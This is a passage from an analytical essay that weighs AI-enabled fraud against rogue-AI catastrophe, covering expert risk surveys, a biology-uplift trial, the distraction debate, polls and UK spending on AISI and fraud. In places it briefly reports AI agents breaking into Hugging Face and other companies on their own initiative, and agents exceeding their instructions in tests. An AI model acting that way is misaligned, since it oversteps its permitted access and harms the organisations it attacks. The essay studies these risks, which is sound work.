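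AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the group's survey against the charge that worried researchers are more likely to respond. The invitations do not mention risk, and in 2023 the respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it is less reassuring about accuracy, because people who have barely considered a question are unlikely to have worked out the answer. Some of them may have used "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

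AI Impacts still thinks the guesses are worth having. Governments have to rely on some guess about the risk, even if they decide to do nothing. The survey also disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. But the group doesn't consider the forecasts highly reliable, and recommends investigating further rather than acting on the exact numbers. This position is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it first appears. A guess of 5% can justify paying for research into the problem, but a government can't use it to decide whether to spend $1 billion or $10 billion.

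In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) gives a stronger defence of acting on rough estimates. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100 launches. The engineers had few past launches to work from either, but their rough estimate still deserved more weight than management's figure.

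The example makes the case for worrying about AI look stronger than it is, as Price partly recognises. The engineers had designed the part that failed and knew how cold affected it. No one understands a future AI system that well. Delaying a launch also did little harm compared with losing the crew, whereas strict limits on AI could do a great deal of harm by delaying medicines and other benefits. Price's principle works best for precautions that sacrifice little, such as testing a model properly before release.

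A rule that always gives priority to preventing the larger expected harm can also be exploited by anyone willing to invent a big enough disaster, however unlikely. Suppose a stranger claims that he will cause harm worth a billion billion dollars unless you hand over your wallet. If you give him one chance in a trillion of telling the truth, the expected harm is still $1 million, so under this rule you would hand it over. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

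Price replies, correctly, that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, but his reply relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The problem also arises for individual projects. The whole risk may be several per cent, while a single research programme lowers it by two in a million, a change nobody could detect. A government can partly avoid this by paying for measurable results, such as a drop in how often agents exceed their instructions in realistic tests. But it still wouldn't know how much those results reduce the chance of catastrophe.

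### Misuse can be catastrophic too

Criminal use of AI could cause a catastrophe as well as the fraud losses compared so far, and the experts' probabilities include catastrophes that people cause deliberately. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to extinction. One is accidents and misuse, especially with biological or chemical weapons, and the other is AI systems that pursue their own goals. A researcher who answers "5%" may be thinking mainly of either route. The published medians combine the two and can't be separated, so they overstate the expected harm from rogue AI alone.

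Swoboda and colleagues mention that researchers easily repurposed a drug-design AI to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. Someone would still have to make them, and laboratory work takes practical skills that are hard to learn from text. The best evidence on how much AI helps with those skills comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading chatbots with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without chatbots.

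Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The difference isn't statistically significant, but nine successes in total are too few for a precise estimate. The results are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

The chatbot group did slightly better on other measures. In that group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group, and the chatbot group got further at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues monitored. In an analysis added after the trial, they estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

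The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, or about people with a team and more than eight weeks. It is also consistent with the concern of developers who added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. The trial didn't rule out a 2.6-fold increase, which would matter if many people were trying. The models have also improved since. According to the World Internet Conference, an international group of scientists warned in April 2026 that AI was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse, but this was an expert judgement rather than a repeat of the trial with newer models.

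The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good prediction record) gave it 70%. Members of the public gave it 35%. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Spending on the security of hospitals and power stations would help in several of these cases.

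### Setting priorities without probabilities

The World Internet Conference avoids the dispute over probabilities by sorting risks according to their urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people a harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Different combinations of the two call for different kinds of work.

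| | Limited harm that people can correct | Widespread harm |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Contain it quickly, warn others and help victims | If it would be hard to reverse, test before release, set limits in advance and keep the means to shut the system down |
| **Less urgent** | Routine checks and periodic review | If it builds up slowly, monitor it for years and adjust |

A wave of voice-clone scams belongs in the top left, and effects on jobs and education in the bottom right. Dangerous capabilities and highly autonomous systems belong in the top right, and the conference recommends particular caution with any advance towards superintelligence. Risks of the same class can go in different boxes, so an AI-assisted pathogen would go in the top right although most other crime would not.

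The conference finds that current pressure is greatest in crime, false information and failures of critical systems, where harm is already happening. It considers catastrophic risks potentially severe, but says people don't yet understand what would trigger them. Part of its evidence is a count of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media, kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The count rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. The conference acknowledges that the count doesn't measure how often harm occurs, because journalists may just be covering AI more. A count of news reports will also always give more weight to crime than to a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

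This approach suits officials who have to act without agreed probabilities, because it assigns different work to different risks instead of deciding which risk matters more. A police unit that warns people about scams and a laboratory that tests models before release are both necessary. But the conference sets no numerical thresholds, and its scheme provides no way to divide $100 million between the two. Judging urgency also still involves probability, because deciding how long people have to prevent a loss of control requires some view of how soon one might happen.

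### Present harms that raise the chance of catastrophe

Present harm from AI could also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes this argument using the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor". Such a factor may not destroy humanity's future by itself, but it makes that outcome more likely or makes people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push governments towards more dangerous weapons.

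Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI can raise the risk of catastrophe without becoming superintelligent. Competition over AI between countries can weaken cooperation and discourage safety precautions. Large technology companies can also put pressure on governments. In 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a law that would make platforms pay for news. A company might resist a safety rule in the same way. These routes to greater danger are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer them as a hypothesis and don't estimate how much they add to the risk.

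Fraud could contribute in a similar way. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals imitate senior American officials in AI-generated voice messages to try to get money, information or access to accounts. These campaigns use the same method as a voice-clone scam, but the victim may be someone who would have to act in an emergency. An official who can no longer trust a colleague's voice will respond more slowly to a real warning about a runaway system.

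If fighting fraud also lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the formula for harm averted adds *d* × *D* to its benefit, where *d* is the reduction in that chance and *D* is the loss a catastrophe would cause. For most anti-fraud measures the addition is probably small. The hypothetical payment-delay system prevents about $20.9 million in losses, so to double its value it would have to lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by about two in a million. That is as much as the hypothetical programme of research on controlling AI agents achieves, and it's hard to see how delaying bank transfers could do it. Secure ways for officials to confirm each other's identity could more plausibly lower the chance, because they protect the people who would have to respond.

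## Does fear of rogue AI draw attention away from crime?

According to the distraction argument, the more people talk about a future AI catastrophe, the less they will do about present harms. In the best experiments, reading about extinction did not consistently make people worry less about present harms. The argument is more plausible for newsrooms and parliaments, which have limited space and time, but there is much less evidence about them.

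### The argument and who makes it

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete over AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that "doomsday talk" lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

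Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, has made a similar argument since at least 2023. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she told CNN in late 2026 that talk of hypothetical autonomous machines draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the concentration of power. The Argentine outlet MDZ's *el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo* reports her view that OpenAI attracts investors and the media by using mathematical breakthroughs to suggest a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

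Gebru's examples of present harm don't include fraud, but in September 2026 Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, made a similar argument about crime. In TechRadar's *Stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*, he calls the latest extinction warnings "clearly a marketing move" and points instead to automated scams. Surfshark estimates worldwide losses to deepfake fraud at $2.19 billion. It also sells anti-scam tools, so it has a commercial interest in people fearing scams.

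Applied to crime, the argument needs two premises:

1. Talk of rogue AI takes up more of something limited, such as public concern, news coverage or lawmakers' time.
2. Without that talk, AI-enabled crime would have received a good part of it.

The argument that talk of rogue AI draws attention away from crime depends on two premises. The first is that attention is limited, and the second is that attention given to rogue AI would otherwise go to crime. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, but the argument also fails without the second. An editor who drops a story about runaway agents may replace it with one about an election.

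The claim that companies profit from fear of rogue AI is separate from the claim that this fear draws attention away from crime, and either could be true without the other.

### What happens when people read about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They took real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

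Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI would cause the problem or be capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred.

The extinction headlines did increase ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading no headlines.

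| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1, February (3,000 people) | Study 2, May (3,000 people) | Study 3, June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not comparable | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

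Five of the six changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, although only one is clearly more than chance. The sixth is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they corrected for the number of tests. The fall then narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = 0.051, against 0.05).

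The fall did not reappear in Study 3, which is a better reason to doubt it than its missing a threshold by a thousandth. Study 3 had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 would be surprising. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so there could still be an effect limited to Britain.

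The experiments give only indirect evidence about attention to crime. Among immediate harms, participants worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, and the published results don't give a separate figure for fraud. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage.

A more basic limit is that participants could give every risk a high rating, such as nine out of ten for both extinction and misinformation. An editor who prints five stories about extinction has to leave out five others, and a minister with time for one bill has to choose its subject. Reading about extinction did not mean that participants saw fewer stories about scams. The result is therefore weak evidence of how institutions divide their time, even if it holds for individuals.

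### People fear other people more

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared at the end of September, after weeks of news about rogue agents and extinction. In the poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. 73% were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so many people evidently hold both worries.

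CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which surveyed 2,051 adults in mid-September, also found that more respondents worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own to harm people, though a majority worried about each.

These answers are evidence against the idea that rogue AI dominates public thinking about AI. But they don't show that people worry most about scams. "Harm to humanity" suggests something much bigger than a fake call from a grandson, and someone afraid of terrorists with an AI-designed virus would also have chosen humans.

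In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The pollsters did not specify who was behind the hacking, so some respondents may have been thinking of criminals, and others of the AI agents that had broken into companies by themselves over the summer.

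Answers also depend on the options a poll offers. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The share of the public worried about extinction is therefore 37%, or 63% if those who saw a moderate risk are included.

### Did the July incidents change public opinion?

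Quinnipiac polls offer the closest thing to a comparison of public opinion before and after the Hugging Face break-in. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this was up 11 points from April 2025. In September, two months after the break-in, the figure was 53%.

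Concern about everyday harm had therefore grown well before the break-in and hardly changed afterwards. If fear of rogue AI were a powerful distraction, this concern would probably have fallen more. But the question covers lost jobs, worse schools and much else, so concern could have shifted away from fraud without changing the total much. Comparing answers over time to Quinnipiac's question about humans and agents would have been a better test, but Quinnipiac reported no earlier answers to it.

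In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September, according to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance. In the same poll, 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, so the lack of a clear change can't be explained by people not having heard the warnings.

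Some surveys can't show whether fear of rogue AI draws attention away from crime, because their questions don't specify the danger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Someone who had lost money to a voice-cloning scam and someone afraid of superintelligence could both have given that answer.

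### Do news and politics neglect present harms?

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI and speculative risks. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms and risks of AI, which they sorted into 14 categories. They argue that despite this research, governments gave priority to speculative catastrophes at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain and in a parallel G7 process.

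Their review is good evidence that researchers had documented many present harms. It is weaker evidence about the summits, because they counted academic papers and did not examine what governments discussed. The Bletchley declaration did cover misuse, but a declaration can list a subject that nobody spent much time on.

Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction argument's claims "largely unsupported". They point out that President Biden's executive order on AI addressed fraud, bias and disinformation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They think it is natural for an international summit to concentrate on global dangers, just as a climate summit spends more time on warming than on habitat loss.

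Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. That is a reason to check the paper's examples, which are accurate but selective. A few laws about present harms show that extinction warnings did not stop all such work, but not how many more laws there would have been without the warnings.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a similar case in Britain, where a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The near-term dangers it listed included two crimes, cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material. The committee had clearly heard the warnings without being distracted by them, but it must have thought they might distract others.

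As evidence about public interest, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches related to AI ethics and present harms had grown or held steady while talk of existential risk increased. This is somewhat reassuring, but the analysis predates the events of 2026 and doesn't isolate crime. Interest in AI as a whole also soared after ChatGPT appeared, so searches on a subject could hold steady while its share of public attention to AI fell.

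The two sides may be measuring attention differently, one by crime's share of coverage and the other by the number of stories. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI in one month, 20 of them about fraud, and then, after a wave of extinction warnings, prints 200 in a later month, 24 of them about fraud. Critics can point out that fraud's share fell from 20% to 12%, while defenders can reply that readers got four more stories about it. The number of stories probably matters more for warning potential victims, but the share matters more when subjects compete for a fixed slot, such as a day of parliamentary debate.

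Researchers could test whether fear of rogue AI draws attention away from crime by counting news stories and parliamentary speeches about AI-enabled crime in the weeks before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon, a researcher, resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and his warning made news around the world. The timing of his resignation had nothing to do with fraud, so a sudden drop in crime coverage, without a similar drop in other subjects, would be much better evidence of distraction than anything now available.

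Critics of the September coverage mostly complained about who got to speak. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists assumed the people who build AI know the most about its dangers. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Nature made a similar objection in 2023. The objection would hold even if everyone involved were sincere.

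Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of crimes such as money laundering, so a debate they dominate will probably miss much of what matters about fraud. Neither article measures how often fraud investigators or victims appeared in the coverage.

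### Do companies profit from the fear?

People have doubted AI companies' sincerity since the 2023 statement on extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if industry leaders thought their existing or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Because they had not done so, they presumably did not believe the systems were that dangerous.

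A stronger claim is that the warnings are marketing, meant to attract investors by making AI sound powerful enough to end the world. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose 2024 post Swoboda and colleagues discuss, adds that companies use talk of existential risk to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they cause now.

The argument that fear of rogue AI draws attention away from crime has some merit. A fraud victim can already ask why a chatbot wrote the scammer's letters, but nobody can claim compensation for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. However, Swoboda and colleagues point out that frightening people about AI is a risky way to avoid regulation, because the fear may lead to stricter rules straight away. They also doubt that the warnings caused the boom in investment. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

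Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues on commercial grounds against the claim that AI companies' warnings of extinction are marketing. The companies need fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. The warnings have instead led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, so as marketing they would be "a massive failure". Polls fit this view. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 48% told Politico's pollsters they wanted development paused. However, the warnings may be aimed at investors, and these polls did not look at investors separately.

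The source of a warning also matters. Coxon accused Anthropic of recklessness while leaving the company, so the warning is unlikely to have been advertising. Big Technology notes that whistleblowers can have incentives, such as book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but says this doesn't invalidate their claims. Employees also called for slower development in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

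The hardest statement to interpret is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

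Admitting evaluators would burden a company far less than stopping work. A slowdown that applied to everyone could even benefit the leading companies by making them harder to catch and saving them some of the expense of the race. But a chief executive who truly feared the race, and believed that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, would make much the same proposal. The same belief would give worried executives a reason to reject the 2023 demand that they shut their data centres. The essay is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or self-interest.

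Actions that cost a company money are better evidence. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is hard to explain as a sales technique, though a model that misbehaved after release could have cost the company more.

Warnings about rogue AI could still be true even if they are partly self-serving, as sceptics claim. Surfshark benefits from warning about deepfake fraud because it sells anti-scam tools, but the fraud is real. Self-serving warnings also wouldn't necessarily draw attention away from crime. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of the most detailed accounts of criminals using their products, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to distract the public from crime.

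### Can worry about crime crowd out rogue AI?

The reverse claim, that fear of crime draws attention away from rogue AI, is just as coherent but has been discussed much less. Fraud has victims who write to their representatives, but a lasting loss of control over AI hasn't had any victims yet. Officials who are constantly dealing with new scams may never prepare for it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the idea that a focus on nearer harms could draw attention away from rogue AI. It argues that extinction messages have not produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and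 mental health. If campaigners take this advice, they may win public support for regulation that does little to prevent loss of control. But the paper's examples of nearer harms don't include fraud, so its results can't show that crime in particular draws attention away from rogue AI.

In California, Newsom approved rules on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, but this may not show that concern about crime draws attention away from rogue AI. He justified the veto by citing the burden on the state's AI companies and the possible danger from smaller models, which the bill did not cover, so he might well have vetoed it even if deepfakes did not exist.

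Many people reject both claims because they think concern about one danger tends to increase concern about others. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this view and cites Hoes and Gilardi's results. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on present problems could also help prevent extinction. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

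The contrast between present crime and future rogue AI has also become less sharp since 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Transformer in February that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Agents have since broken into Hugging Face. Journalists who cover that break-in are reporting a present harm, and their stories may well make readers think about hackers too. Bengio's own example of a neglected danger is the use of AI to entrench monopolies and political power, which is neither fraud nor rogue AI.

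Some competition between the two risks is unavoidable. Price wants governments to deal with both short-term and long-term dangers but accepts that time and money are finite, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs between risks are real. How much the risks compete depends on the measure. A legislature can work on both at once by debating faster repair of security flaws, but if it has to choose between payment delays and rules for testing AI agents, it will have to postpone work on one of the risks, whatever its members worry about.

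## How are money and staff divided between the two risks?

Britain offers the best comparison because its government funds work on both risks and publishes some of the figures. It plans to spend over £250 million on fighting fraud between 2026 and 2029, or about £83 million a year. AISI, its institute for testing advanced AI, was due to receive £60 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. The budgets are similar in size, but AISI also works on crime, and the fraud money also covers fraud that doesn't involve AI.

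The table gives the clearest figures for each risk. The rows can't be added up because they cover different periods and some overlap.

| Aimed at | Money or staff | Payer | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | £40m | UK government | Announced October 2026 | A unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents |
| Rogue AI | £27m | Governments, companies and charities | First round, 2026 | Alignment Project research grants |
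| Mostly rogue AI | About $40m | Open Philanthropy | 2025 | Planned grants for technical AI safety research |
| Both | £60m a year | UK government | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | AISI's planned budget |
| Both | £120m | UK government | Announced October 2026 | Extra money for AISI |
| Both | Up to $10m | US Congress | 2024 | The American counterpart of AISI |
| Both | £130m | UK government | Announced October 2026 | AI tools for cyber defence and for finding security flaws |
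| Both | £90m | UK government | Three years from 2026 | Help for organisations to resist cyberattacks |
| Both | About 150 engineers | AI developers | 2026 | Security, reliability and privacy |
| Crime | Over £250m | UK government | 2026 to 2029 | All fraud against individuals and businesses |
| Crime | £173m | UK banks and payment firms | Year from October 2024 | Repayments to people tricked into sending money |
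| Crime | Not published | UK Home Office | From March 2026 | INTERPOL's Operation Shadow Storm |
| Crime and other work | About $425m | US government | 2024 | The whole Federal Trade Commission, including competition cases |

### How AISI came to work on crime

AISI opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The release also mentioned fraud, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

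MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described the change as a move beyond existential risks. But Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

AISI's later grants suggest it kept working on rogue AI. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million programme, the first after the renaming, with grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI security and safety. Hogarth's examples of suitable subjects included resistance to misuse and human oversight of autonomous systems. That summer, AISI announced the Alignment Project, which is about keeping AI systems under control.

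The renaming complicates the distraction argument. The government said the institute would not focus on bias, one of the present harms that critics say get too little attention. But it gave crime, another present harm, its own team.

### What AISI's money buys

Before the incidents of summer 2026, the government did not plan for AISI to grow. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that funds AISI, set aside £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a 9% cut before inflation. It described this funding as enough to maintain current operations. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's research budget.

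The extra £120 million was part of a package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't specify how many years the money covers. If AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year, more than the yearly average for the fraud strategy. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the announcement as coming amid growing concern about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. A cyber scare two days earlier had also added to the pressure. AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, and governments and companies had shut down websites to protect them.

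Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue agents. This is the clearest example of British money for rogue AI alone. But investigators often can't tell at first whether a criminal is directing an agent, so the unit will probably investigate some crimes too. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, for example, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

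The largest sum for AI security went to detecting and countering biological threats, not to fraud or rogue AI. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, puts it at £165 million, out of more than £415 million for the main security measures. That spending fits the concern about catastrophic misuse, although better disease detection would also help in a natural epidemic.

The Alignment Project pays researchers outside AISI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that the fund had reached £27 million and was awarding its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The Alignment Project lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and public bodies in Canada and Australia among its other funders.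 So the £27 million is not all British public money, and AISI's contribution may already be included in AISI's budget.

A testing institute also needs access to the models, which a larger budget can't guarantee. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026), President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. The British government later worked with the White House to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models.

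### What the fraud money buys

The £250 million figure comes from the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026). According to Vixio's *UK's New Fraud Strategy Represents Renewed Push to Combat its Fastest-Growing Crime*, the previous strategy, from 2023, provided £100 million to fight fraud, so the new headline sum is two and a half times as large.

The Home Office has committed £31 million to an Online Crime Centre, where police and intelligence agencies share data with banks, phone companies and technology firms. If a bank identifies an account used by a scammer, for example, the centre could help other companies block the phone numbers and websites connected to it. The centre will deal first with online fraud and high-volume cybercrime.

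A National Fraud Squad, with officers from the National Crime Agency, the City of London Police and regional crime units, investigates the most serious offenders. The 2023 strategy promised it 400 new posts. The police also have 146 fraud and cyber volunteers, who mostly give advice. A trial in London suggests advice can help. Police gave out leaflets, visited people at risk of courier fraud and installed call blockers, and offences that caused a loss fell by half in the three boroughs where they concentrated this work. The Home Office doesn't give a figure for comparable areas without the campaign, so some of the fall may have happened anyway.

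Britain also pays for work abroad, where many scam compounds are. In March 2026, INTERPOL launched Operation Shadow Storm, a task force funded by the Home Office, to pursue the people who run scam centres and the money they take. The task force can use INTERPOL's system for asking banks to stop suspicious payments across borders. The UK government's *Global taskforce launched to hunt down overseas scammers* adds that the task force will start with compounds in Southeast Asia. Neither announcement gives the cost. The operation also covers human trafficking, so some of its benefits would not appear in figures for fraud losses.

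### Why the totals mislead

The fraud strategy covers all fraud against individuals and businesses. Only some of the work is specific to AI, such as a project to improve deepfake detection. But general measures such as payment checks also stop AI-enabled scams, so the amount spent on AI-enabled crime is more than the cost of the AI-specific projects and less than the full £83 million a year.

AISI's published budget has the opposite problem, because it doesn't separate work on rogue AI from work on misuse. If AISI spends between a third and two-thirds of its original £60 million on rogue AI, that is £20 million to £40 million. For fraud, one could count the full £83 million, or only 4% of it (£3.3 million), based on the share of losses reported to the FBI in complaints that mention AI. Under these rough assumptions, British spending on AI-enabled fraud could be anything from about a twelfth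 of AISI's spending on rogue AI to four times as much.

Cybersecurity spending should count towards both risks, because the same defences keep out criminals and rogue AI agents. Counting it under only one risk would decide which one appears to get more money. The October package includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend networks, and £70 million for a centre that looks for security flaws. In April, the UK government (2026) had announced another £90 million over three years to make organisations more resistant to cyberattacks.

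The totals also leave out ordinary public budgets. Local police forces, prosecutors and courts all work on fraud, and a separate authority deals with fraud against the government. University researchers may also study alignment without a grant from any AI safety programme. The totals probably leave out much more for fraud than for alignment, because fraud is an old crime that many institutions deal with as part of their normal work.

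Private spending is even harder to count. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to repay most victims who were tricked into transferring money. In the first year they returned £173 million, or 88% of the losses covered. This sum is compensation and doesn't show how much banks spend on prevention, though having to refund victims gives them a reason to spend on it. Social media companies also pay people to remove scam advertisements, but they rarely separate that cost from their other moderation costs.

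Rising fraud is also changing how banks investigate scams. In Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?*, Daniel Wagner of the banking technology company Q2 Holdings says that when fraud was relatively rare, people could investigate by hand and a bank could take two weeks to work out what had happened. Banks no longer have that long, he says, and AI now does the work. A bank's spending on AI may therefore include a good deal of fraud prevention that doesn't appear in any public budget.

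AI developers' spending is the largest unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic describe criminals they have banned, but their public reports don't include the cost of the teams that find them. Spending on alignment is hard to define because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could describe the same work as safety or product development. Promises also don't show what a company actually spends. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

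### The American figures

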